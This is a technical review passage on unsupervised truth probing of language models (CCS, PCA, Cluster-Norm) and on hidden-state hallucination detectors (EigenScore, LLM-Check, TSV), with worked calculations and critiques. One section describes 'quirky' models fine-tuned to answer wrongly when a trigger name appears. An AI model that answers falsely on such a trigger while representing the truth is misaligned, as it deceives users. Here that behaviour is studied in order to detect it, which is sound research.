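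Later work does test CCS on plain factual statements. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS on Llama-2-7b with statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection and reached 99% to 100% on cities, translations and number comparisons when probing the answer token. These are easy template statements, on which supervised probes also do very well.

The claim that CCS can find what a model knows, rather than what it outputs, rested largely on one test. Burns and colleagues put absurd question-and-answer pairs before each prompt, including one that places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They expected the model to imitate these pairs and answer incorrectly. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

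The result is real, but it applies mainly to UnifiedQA's encoder. The other models mostly ignored the prefix, and the mean accuracy of the models' own answers fell only from 67.2% to 65.4%. When Burns and colleagues probed UnifiedQA's decoder instead, CCS accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

They also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. So the prefix may have hurt UnifiedQA because it was odd text to put before a film review, not because the model was copying falsehoods. If so, the test shows that CCS tolerates strange prompts, which is useful, but not that CCS can identify the right answer when the model outputs a false one.

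Burns and colleagues state that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. Even then, CCS can recover only what the model represents as true, which may be consistent but wrong.

### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the assumption that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. They proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS losses perfectly.

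To prove this, let h be any such feature, such as one that is 1 if the question contains the letter "z" and 0 if it doesn't. Consider a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The outputs add up to 1, so the consistency loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0. One of the outputs is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0. Averaging the "Yes" output with 1 minus the "No" output gives h, so the probe answers "yes" to every question with a "z" in it. Its loss is as low as that of a probe that answers every question correctly.

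A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It starts with any probe and, for any chosen set of questions, replaces the outputs p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which flips the verdict from "yes" to "no" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it favors outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard that as a flaw and instead use the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.1 before and after the change. With this correction, any pattern of verdicts can be produced without changing the loss.

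These theorems show that such probes exist, but they do not show that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A linear probe can generalize to new questions only if it uses a feature that the hidden states contain, and a model may have no direction for the letter "z". However, the losses do not favor truth over any other yes-or-no feature that the model does represent. The feature the probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

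Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised methods by planting features in the prompts. In the simplest experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random initialization, separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

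Real data doesn't end in "Banana" or "Shed", so another version of the experiment used something more natural. The prompt included a randomly chosen opinion, attributed to an expert called Alice, that the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

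In a third version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text, but the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes matched the answer she would have given on company texts, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right topic.

The effects varied by model and dataset. The planted words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and its probes followed Alice's opinion only after it was repeated several times. On topic classification, the simpler methods tended to find the topic in Chinchilla despite the planted words, because the topic was the more prominent feature. These exceptions support Farquhar and colleagues' general conclusion that the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent, which is sometimes the correct one.

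They also doubt the reply that a model has only a few truth-like features, which a researcher could list and inspect. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is consistent under negation.

### What the contrast pairs and the losses contribute

If the losses don't single out truth, something else must explain why CCS beat the models' own answers. In a forum post, *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) attributed the performance to the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues had also tried simpler methods on the same pairs. One subtracts the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector for each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Another looks for a direction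 that splits the differences into two clusters. Emmons calculated that these methods reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS.

Since guessing gives 50%, those percentages make the methods look slightly closer than they are. The figures in the post are 69.2% and 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS, so PCA achieves about 91% of CCS's gain over guessing. The current version of the 2022 paper gives 70.1% and 70.2%, which narrows the gap. Either way, most of the gain comes from constructing the pairs and subtracting each group's average.

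The post also shows why such different methods agree. Let X be the value of the "Yes" vector along some direction and Y the value of the "No" vector. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The two squares are large when the values are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore selects for much the same properties as the CCS losses. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose.

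Schouten and Bloem then trained with one CCS loss at a time to measure what each contributes. On five datasets where CCS normally works, the confidence loss alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%. The consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%, which is surprising because consistency is the rationale for CCS.

The confidence loss was meant only to rule out the useless answer of 0.5 for both statements in a pair. Schouten and Bloem blocked that answer by other means and left the confidence loss out, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%. They concluded that its main effect is to pull the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. Along a direction with little variation, both outputs lie near 0.5 and add up to about 1, so the pair is trivially consistent. A meaningful test of consistency is whether the two values before the sigmoid cancel relative to their size.

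That idea leads to a simpler calculation, which finds the direction w of length 1 that makes the sum of (w · h₊)(w · h₋) over all pairs most negative. The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix, so a computer can calculate it directly, without a random start. On one inference dataset, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the start, while the direct method scored 82%. Where CCS was stable, the two methods were practically equal in accuracy.

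The calculation also shows where PCA can go wrong. The calculation keeps only the last term of the variance formula, but PCA also favours directions where the two squares are large, and these directions can be unrelated to the contrast. When Schouten and Bloem probed the full stop after a statement instead of the answer word, PCA fell to 51% on the city statements, while CCS had 98% and the direct method 99%. Emmons's near-equality therefore holds for the 2022 setup, which probes the answer itself, but can fail elsewhere.

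Farquhar and colleagues' objection applies to both methods, and COPA, one of the original ten datasets, provides a naturally occurring example. COPA gives a short event and two possible causes or effects, and asks which is more plausible. The direction that Schouten and Bloem's method ranked first did no better than guessing. When they looked at the examples with the most extreme values, they found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, such as guests who were gracious and guests who went hungry. The direction ranked second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

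Eigenvalue sizes help to spot such cases because they show whether one contrast dominates or several are similarly strong. They can't show whether the dominant contrast is truth. Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to identify the first direction, and they needed labels to learn that the second was better.

### Other losses and Cluster-Norm

Fry and colleagues replaced the losses with a single trade-off. Along a direction of length 1, let D be the average squared difference between the two values in a pair and M the average squared sum. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

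λM − (1 − λ)D

A low value means that the two sides lie far apart and roughly opposite each other. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between D and M, and λ = 0 is the same as PCA on the differences. With the best λ, accuracy averaged 75.6% over five datasets, against 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for PCA. Fry and colleagues chose λ with labels, so the comparison favours their loss over the fully unsupervised methods. A better balance also doesn't solve the problem of a planted feature, which can satisfy both D and M.

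Cluster-Norm, introduced by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, targets the planted features directly. A planted word like "Banana" misleads the probe even though it appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel out. Their explanation is that the model represents combinations of features, so the effect of ending in "positive" or "negative" depends on the planted word.

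Suppose the "positive" and "negative" texts differ along some direction by an average of 12 when the planted word "Banana" follows and 8 when "Shed" follows. A favourable review adds 1 to the difference and an unfavourable one subtracts 1, so the differences are 13 and 11 with "Banana", and 9 and 7 with "Shed". Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall average of 10, which leaves 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the sign depends only on the planted word. Subtracting 12 from the "Banana" pairs and 8 from the "Shed" pairs would instead leave 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the sign would depend only on the review's sentiment.

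Cluster-Norm does this without information about which word is in which prompt. It averages the two hidden states of each pair, groups similar averages with a clustering algorithm, and then normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately inside each group. Averaging protects the answer because one text in every pair is true and the other false, so truth should largely cancel in the average and play no part in the grouping.

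| Mistral-7B on film reviews | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, planted random words | 53% | 77% |
| PCA, planted random words | 51% | 81% |
| CCS, Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% |
| PCA, Alice's opinion | 68% | 69% |

Supervised logistic regression reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair recovers much of the loss in three of the four rows. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion, though most fell to chance on the reviews. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried.

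Cluster-Norm has two limitations. A distraction that differs between the two texts of a pair, like the pleasant and unpleasant outcomes in COPA, cancels in the average just as truth does, so the clustering cannot detect it. And if nearly all the questions in a cluster have the same right answer, normalising that cluster removes most of the truth signal, just as normalising unbalanced data does in ordinary CCS.

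Laurito and colleagues also tested another weakness, sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA improve when the prompt includes an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues repeated this on CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% with the instruction, and 76% when the prompt also attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". With Cluster-Norm, accuracy was 65%, 74% and 76%.

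Logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, so the hidden states evidently contained the information each time. The wording changed how easily an unsupervised method could find it, and someone without labels cannot know which wording is best.

### Tests on models that give wrong answers

The film-review experiments distract a probe with something irrelevant. A more direct test of the original aim uses a model that gives wrong answers although it can represent the right ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) builds such models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts sums whose first digit is one too high.

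They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The low baseline was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, with an AUROC of 0.53, and the high baseline was a supervised probe trained and tested with Alice, with an AUROC of 0.87. CCS and PCA each closed 54% of the gap between these baselines, reaching an AUROC of about 0.71. Supervised logistic regression on the same contrast pairs closed 75%, reaching about 0.79.

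Burns and colleagues intended the method for any unlabelled data, though, not for a hand-picked set on which the model is known to be truthful. When Mallen and colleagues trained on all the examples, including Bob's, CCS closed only 15% of the gap and PCA 36% (AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.65), even though the researchers used true labels to decide which side counted as "true". This is most likely because mixing Alice's and Bob's examples gives the probe another prominent feature to find, much as the planted opinions did. Without labels, a user can't easily remove the examples that cause this.

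In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) retested CCS and PCA on Llama 3.1 under conditions closer to practice, along with several other methods that don't use labels for the task. On political statements with both a fact-check verdict and a party leaning, most methods classified them by party even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also trained on unbalanced data, including sets of computer commands in which 99% or all were safe.

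Their last test closely parallels error detection because it mixes questions that have a definite answer with questions that don't. They combined solutions to school mathematics problems with statements of political values, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value statements scores in the middle. The confidence loss in CCS pushes the scores for every pair towards the extremes, whether or not the model has an answer.

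No method did reliably well on any of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised probes and adding supervised training on an easier task, but these helped only in some cases.

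## EigenScore

*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computes EigenScore by sampling several answers to one question and using their hidden states to measure how much the answers disagree. A high score is a warning of a possible error. Unlike contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels but still has to fit a direction to a set of questions, EigenScore requires no fitting. Like semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, it relies on agreement between answers, but it compares their hidden states instead of their wording, so it doesn't need a second model to group them by meaning.

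### From K answers to one number

The model answers the question K times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ. The detector saves one hidden state per answer, the last token's at a middle layer. For LLaMA-7B and K = 10, that gives ten vectors of 4,096 numbers. The detector subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries, and then measures, for each pair of answers, how closely the two vectors vary together across the 4,096 positions. The results form a 10-by-10 covariance matrix C, with each vector's own variance on the diagonal. The score is

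EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(C + αI) = (1/K) × (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

Here I is the identity matrix, α is a small constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.001, and the λs are the eigenvalues of C + αI. Each eigenvalue measures how far the answers spread along one of K independent directions. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

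If two answers' vectors each have variance 1 and their covariance is c, the eigenvalues are 1.001 + c and 1.001 − c. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Covariance c | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.501 and 0.501 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.901 and 0.101 | −0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.991 and 0.011 | −1.91 |
| 1 (identical) | 2.001 and 0.001 | −3.11 |

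The score falls slowly at first and then steeply as the covariance rises. It drops by 0.83 as the covariance goes from 0 to 0.9, and by 1.20 as it goes from 0.99 to 1. Without the constant, identical answers would produce an eigenvalue of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

Two answers with the same text have the same hidden state, so every word-for-word repeat adds an eigenvalue of 0.001. This has a large effect when answers are short. Chen and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-7B answering a question about which country the United States won its independence from. The ten samples contained only "England", "Britain" and "Great Britain". Three eigenvalues were 4.47, 0.28 and 0.04, and the other seven were 0.001. The printed scores match base-10 logarithms, under which each of those seven adds −3. Together they contribute −21 to a total of −22.3, which is divided by ten to give the score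 of −2.23. Most of the score therefore comes from the number of repeats, and the closeness in meaning of "England" and "Britain" affects only the small remainder.

The detector still passed the correct answer, because Chen and colleagues' threshold for this dataset was −1.74. Perplexity, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and SelfCheckGPT all wrongly flagged it. On a question about where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends, nearly all the samples had the form "it starts in Toronto and ends in Ottawa", with different places. Lexical similarity passed the wrong answer because the samples shared so many words, but EigenScore gave it −1.05 and flagged it.

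Choosing a threshold requires labelled answers, though computing the score does not. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold that maximised the square root of c × (1 − w), where c is the share of errors caught and w is the share of correct answers wrongly flagged.

Every answer to a question also gets the same score. When asked who said "have you no sense of decency", LLaMA-7B correctly answered Joseph Nye Welch. Of its ten samples, five named Welch, four Joseph McCarthy and one Stalin. The score was −1.85, so the answer was not flagged. If the model's main answer had been McCarthy, the score would have been the same and the error would not have been flagged.

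### Differential entropy and the Gaussian assumption

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by a link to differential entropy, the counterpart of ordinary entropy for continuous quantities. It is large when a distribution is spread out and small, or even negative, when it is concentrated. If vectors with d entries follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance matrix S, their differential entropy is

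H = ½ log det S + (d/2) × (log 2π + 1)

In one dimension, with natural logarithms, a variance of 1 gives an entropy of 1.42 and a variance of 0.01 gives −0.88. The second term is the same for every question, so only the determinant affects the ranking. Chen and colleagues take this result from *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator* (Zhouyin and Liu, 2021). Zhouyin and Liu also point out that strongly correlated variables make the determinant zero. The constant α avoids that problem.

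The link between EigenScore and Gaussian entropy is loose. Sampled answers to a factual question tend to form clumps, such as three vectors for "Canberra" and two for "Sydney", and a Gaussian fits clumps poorly. The entropy formula also uses a different matrix, S, which holds the covariances between the 4,096 entries of a hidden state. Ten samples are far too few to estimate S, so EigenScore uses the small matrix of covariances between answers. *Semantic Volume* (2025), which describes a similar detector, sketches a proof that in high dimensions the log-determinant of the small matrix equals the Gaussian entropy up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter for a detector that only compares scores with a threshold, but the argument still assumes Gaussian vectors.

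Entropy also does not depend on where a distribution is centred, but EigenScore never subtracts the average answer embedding, so whatever the answers have in common produces one large eigenvalue. The effect was small in one of the printed examples, where ten identical answers gave an eigenvalue of 5.24, which added 0.7 to a total of −26.3. The entropy argument is best read as a motivation for the formula, and whether the formula detects errors has to be tested by experiment.

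### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets with about 27,500 questions in total. In CoQA and SQuAD, the model answers questions about a supplied passage. In TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answers from memory. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the model at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). An answer counted as correct if a sentence-similarity model scored it above 0.9 against the reference. A second set of labels used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B with the similarity labels, on a 0–100 scale.

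| Dataset | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.1 | 68.7 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| SQuAD | 57.5 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 74.0 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 83.6 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 |

EigenScore's big leads are on the two datasets that supply a passage, where a wrong answer often means that the model misread the text. The other two datasets test memory, so they come closest to testing for factual errors in the strict sense. EigenScore beat the best rival by 2.5 points on one of them and lost to perplexity by 0.9 on the other, TriviaQA. The other two models show the same pattern, with perplexity winning on TriviaQA by 1.7 points on LLaMA-13B and 2.3 on OPT-6.7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's answers, which are mostly one or two words long, so averaging the token probabilities works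 well.

Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity are fairly weak baselines. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare EigenScore with stronger ones on CoQA, using the settings of an earlier study, which took five samples from LLaMA-7B. EigenScore scored 71.2, SelfCheckGPT 68.7 and semantic entropy 64.9, though the semantic entropy figure is taken from the earlier study. EigenScore's 71.2 is about nine points below the 80.4 in the table, so the test settings made a bigger difference than the choice between EigenScore and semantic entropy.

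EigenScore's results also depended on how answers were labelled. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, its AUROC rose from 76.4 to 83.5 as the ROUGE-L cut-off went from 0.3 to 0.7, and its lead over lexical similarity grew from 0.6 to 4.2 points. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L labels with a language model's judgments, EigenScore's mean AUROC fell from 76.3 to 68.6 on Llama and from 81.7 to 65.6 on Mistral.

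### Layer, token, sample count and temperature

Chen and colleagues varied the main design choices one at a time on LLaMA-7B. On CoQA, hidden states from the first and last layers did significantly worse than those from around the middle. The last token's vector also worked better than an average over all the answer's tokens. This agrees with the practice of most probe researchers, but for a different reason. A probe needs a layer that separates true from false, while EigenScore only needs one where answers with different meanings lie far apart.

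Chen and colleagues tried between 5 and 40 samples on Natural Questions. The AUROC rose until about 15 samples and then levelled off. They recommend 20 as the best trade-off, although their main tests used 10. EigenScore outperformed length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity at every sample count.

Both EigenScore and lexical similarity performed much worse at temperatures above 1, presumably because the model then varies its answers even to questions it can answer correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest a temperature between 0.1 and 1. Limiting the sampler to the few most probable tokens made little difference.

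Generating the samples takes nearly all of EigenScore's running time, since the matrix calculation and the clipping step described below add about 0.06 seconds per question. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) found that EigenScore took about five seconds per question with ten samples on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while a version of SelfCheckGPT took 12 to 13 seconds with twenty samples. In the same tests, EigenScore's PR-AUC was only 0.54 to 0.68.

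The prompt can also change how much the samples vary. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether detectors get worse when models are asked to reason step by step before answering. They made 96 comparisons per detector, combining three such prompts with four models, four datasets and two kinds of label. AUROC fell in 48 comparisons for EigenScore, 64 for perplexity and 68 for the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model. EigenScore got worse less often than the other two, but still did so in half of the comparisons.

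One of the paper's examples shows why sampling helps. Under a step-by-step prompt, a model gave the wrong answer for Walter Matthau's first film and justified it by referring to reliable sources, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But 3 of the 15 samples drawn for EigenScore named the right film, *The Kentuckian*, so the samples still disagreed.

### Errors that the model repeats

Like the other sampling detectors, EigenScore gives its lowest possible risk score to an error that the model repeats in every sample. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaMA-7B was asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups and answered "the Detroit Red Wings" in every sample, for a score of −2.63. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. When asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, the model correctly answered "electors" every time, and the score was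 again −2.63, so no threshold can separate the two answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made markedly fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more. A method that relies on disagreement may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in better models. The count depends on the temperature, since some of these wrong answers would probably vary with more random sampling.

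Tan and colleagues then built test sets in which every error was self-consistent, and others in which none was. They did not test EigenScore, but they did test semantic entropy, which relies on the same assumption. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on the others. Values below 0.5 are unsurprising because the samples for some correct answers vary, which gives those answers higher entropy than the self-consistent errors.

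Supervised probes were affected less. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on repeated errors, which was still lower than its score on varying errors in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the scores for repeated errors in all eight combinations. Different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated an error.

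### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues knew about repeated errors and proposed a remedy. They noticed that hidden states in LLaMA-7B's second-to-last layer contain some extremely large or small values, and suspected that these outliers make the model overconfident. In their examples, the hidden states averaged 15 and 13 outliers for two questions with repeated answers, and 2 and 3 for two questions with varied wrong answers. The four questions were hand-picked, so they are only weak evidence of a general link.

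Feature clipping keeps a running store of 3,000 token vectors and, for each position in the vector, finds the values that cut off the top and bottom 0.2%. It replaces any value beyond these limits with the limit itself. The last layer computes the next token from the clipped vector, so clipping affects the measurement and may also change the answers the model samples.

| Model and dataset | EigenScore without clipping | EigenScore with clipping |
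|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions | 77.1 | 77.9 |

Clipping raised EigenScore's results by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The largest gain for any detector was 1.8 points, for lexical similarity on CoQA, which rose from 74.8 to 76.6. EigenScore's 80.4 on CoQA in the main results already includes clipping, so its fair lead over lexical similarity is 3.8 points, not 5.6. The gains also depend on how the clipping limits are set. When Chen and colleagues took the limits from the current question alone, EigenScore scored 78.1 on CoQA and 74.8 on Natural Questions, which is worse than without clipping.

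The paper's three examples of clipping are not encouraging either. Asked about the top five wine-producing states, the model answered "California" every time without clipping. With clipping, it also sampled Washington, New York and Michigan, and EigenScore flagged the answer. This counted as a success because the dataset's reference answer is "Washington", but California is the largest wine producer in the country. Asked who the player is in the game *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model kept answering "Edward Kenway" until clipping made its answers vary. This again counted as a success because the reference is "third-person perspective", but Edward Kenway is the game's main character. Only the third answer was plainly wrong. The model named Freddie Mercury as the singer of Pink Floyd's "The Great Gig in the Sky". Clipping produced one sample with the right name, Clare Torry, and the score rose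 from −2.63 to −2.38, still well below the threshold.

So clipping lowered the model's confidence in two defensible answers and did not expose the false one. Later researchers don't always use clipping. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), for example, reports EigenScore without it but still uses the last token and the middle layer.

### LLM-Check and other single-answer scores

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) applies the same statistic to a single answer, so it doesn't need to sample several. Its Hidden Score takes the hidden states of all m tokens in the prompt and the answer at one layer, forms an m-by-m matrix of the dot products between each pair of vectors, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. Unlike EigenScore, it doesn't centre the vectors.

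The Hidden Score uses almost the same formula as EigenScore, but EigenScore is high when several answers disagree, whereas the Hidden Score is high when the tokens of one text have very different vectors. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that a model processes false and true text differently, so the spread of the vectors should differ too. This is an empirical hypothesis, and it lacks a rationale as simple as the one behind EigenScore, that a model unsure of a fact will vary its answers. In principle, though, a single-answer score could catch an error that the model repeats across answers, because it doesn't rely on comparing them.

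They tested it on FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages in which people marked any errors. Half of the passages contained errors. Llama-2-7B processed the passages, and EigenScore used extra answers they had sampled from GPT-3.

| Score | AUROC on FAVA-Annotation |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53.2 |
| Hidden Score, layer 20 | 58.4 |
| EigenScore | 59.0 |
| Attention Score, layer 21 | 72.3 |

The Hidden Score and EigenScore were not far above chance. EigenScore was at a disadvantage because the samples came from a different model than the one whose hidden states it used, and the passages were much longer than the short answers in the 2024 tests. The Attention Score, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed alongside the Hidden Score, does not use hidden states directly. It averages the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself. It was the fastest of the three, taking 0.22 seconds per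 example for all 32 layers, compared with 2.72 for the Hidden Score and about 98 for EigenScore, including sampling.

The Hidden Score did no better on 500 passages into which GPT-3 had inserted errors, and for which the reader also had reference texts. It scored 51.4, while a measure of the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities reached 77.0.

*D-Score* (2026) also uses a single pass over one text, but replaces the log-determinant with a count of the directions in the hidden-state matrix whose singular values are close to the largest one. It flags the text if the count exceeds a preset limit. The proposed explanation is that a model reading a false claim may encode both the claim and some evidence against it, which would spread the hidden states over more directions.

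## The truthfulness separator vector

In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) alter a model's hidden states before using them to detect false answers, whereas EigenScore and its relatives use the states as the model computes them. They argue that training a model to predict the next word does not force it to keep true and false answers apart. Their truthfulness separator vector (TSV) is a single steering vector that they add inside the model while it processes a finished answer a second time, so that true and false answers lie further apart at the last layer. They train the vector on a few labelled answers and refine it with a larger set of unlabelled ones.

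### A second pass through the model

The model first answers the question as usual. The detector then runs the question and answer through the model again and adds the vector v to every token's hidden state h at one layer:

h ← h + λv

The vector has as many numbers as a hidden state (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). Park and colleagues set its strength, λ, to 5. The later layers process the altered states, and the detector keeps the last token's vector from the final layer. The answer already exists, so steering can't change it, whereas most other work on steering vectors aims to change what a model writes.

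Adding the same vector to every answer can help separate true answers from false ones only because the later layers are nonlinear. If they were linear, every answer's final vector would shift by the same amount, and the distances between answers would not change. Suppose instead that one step keeps positive values and sets negative ones to 0, and that true answers have the value −3 along some direction and false ones −1. Both come out as 0. After adding 2, the values are −1 and 1, which come out as 0 and 1. Real layers are smoother than this, but the vector has to similarly move the states to a region where the later layers treat the two groups differently.

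Park and colleagues got the best results by adding the vector at layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers worked less well, perhaps because fewer nonlinear steps remained. They tried strengths between 0.1 and 10. Weak ones separated the answers too little, and 10 was worse than 5 because the added vector began to outweigh the original states.

### Prototypes and the truth score

The detector scales the final vector to length 1 and calls the result r. It compares r with two prototypes, μ(true) and μ(false), which are also vectors of length 1 and stand for a typical true and a typical false answer. The similarity is the dot product, which lies between −1 and 1. The score is

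P(true) = exp(κ μ(true) · r) / [exp(κ μ(true) · r) + exp(κ μ(false) · r)]

This formula follows from assuming that each group has a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for points on a sphere. The density is highest at the mean direction and falls off away from it at a rate set by the concentration κ. Ignoring the length of the vectors loses little information, because Park and colleagues found that the length hardly varies in the final layer, where it is about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 300 and 330 in Qwen2.5-7B.

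They use κ = 10. If an answer has a similarity of 0.30 to the "true" prototype and 0.20 to the "false" one, the exponents are 3 and 2, and P(true) is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73. With κ = 1 it would be 0.52, and with κ = 100 it would be above 0.999.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the first exponential gives

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ (μ(true) − μ(false)) · r))

This is the formula for logistic regression without a constant term, so the last step of TSV is a linear probe on the steered state, and the probe's direction is the difference between the prototypes. κ controls how strongly each example influences the vector during training, but it cannot affect the AUROC afterward because it changes the scores without reordering them.

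The training loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to its label. The answer above has a loss of 0.31 if its label is "true" and 1.31 if it is "false". Gradient descent works backwards from this loss through the frozen later layers and adjusts only v. The prototypes move by a running average instead:

μ ← normalise(0.99 μ + 0.01 m)

Here m is the mean of the current vectors in that prototype's group. Both the vector and the prototypes start from random values.

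### Labels for unlabelled answers

After 20 rounds of training on the labelled examples, Park and colleagues add unlabelled answers, which any deployed model produces in large numbers. The partly trained detector labels these answers and then trains on those labels as well. Labelling an answer true whenever P(true) exceeds 0.5 would be a problem if the detector were biased towards "true" at this stage, because it would label nearly everything true and then train on those biased labels.

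Park and colleagues therefore impose a quota using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the best way to move quantities from one set of places to another. The method labels each answer "true" or "false" so that the proportions match those in the labelled examples and the total penalty is as small as possible. The penalty for a label is the negative logarithm of its probability. For example, if the detector rates four unlabelled answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 likely to be true, and half must be false, the method labels the last two false.

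| P(true) | Extra cost of the label "false" | Label under the quota | Mismatch with P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | true | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | true | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | false | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | false | 0.92 |

All four answers would count as true without the quota. With it, the optimal solution labels the last two false. The method also allows fractional labels, but with the published settings the exact solution here gives labels within 0.005 of 0 or 1. Park and colleagues use a fast approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, and stop it after three rounds. In this example, three rounds would relabel only the last answer, so the procedure may miss the quota.

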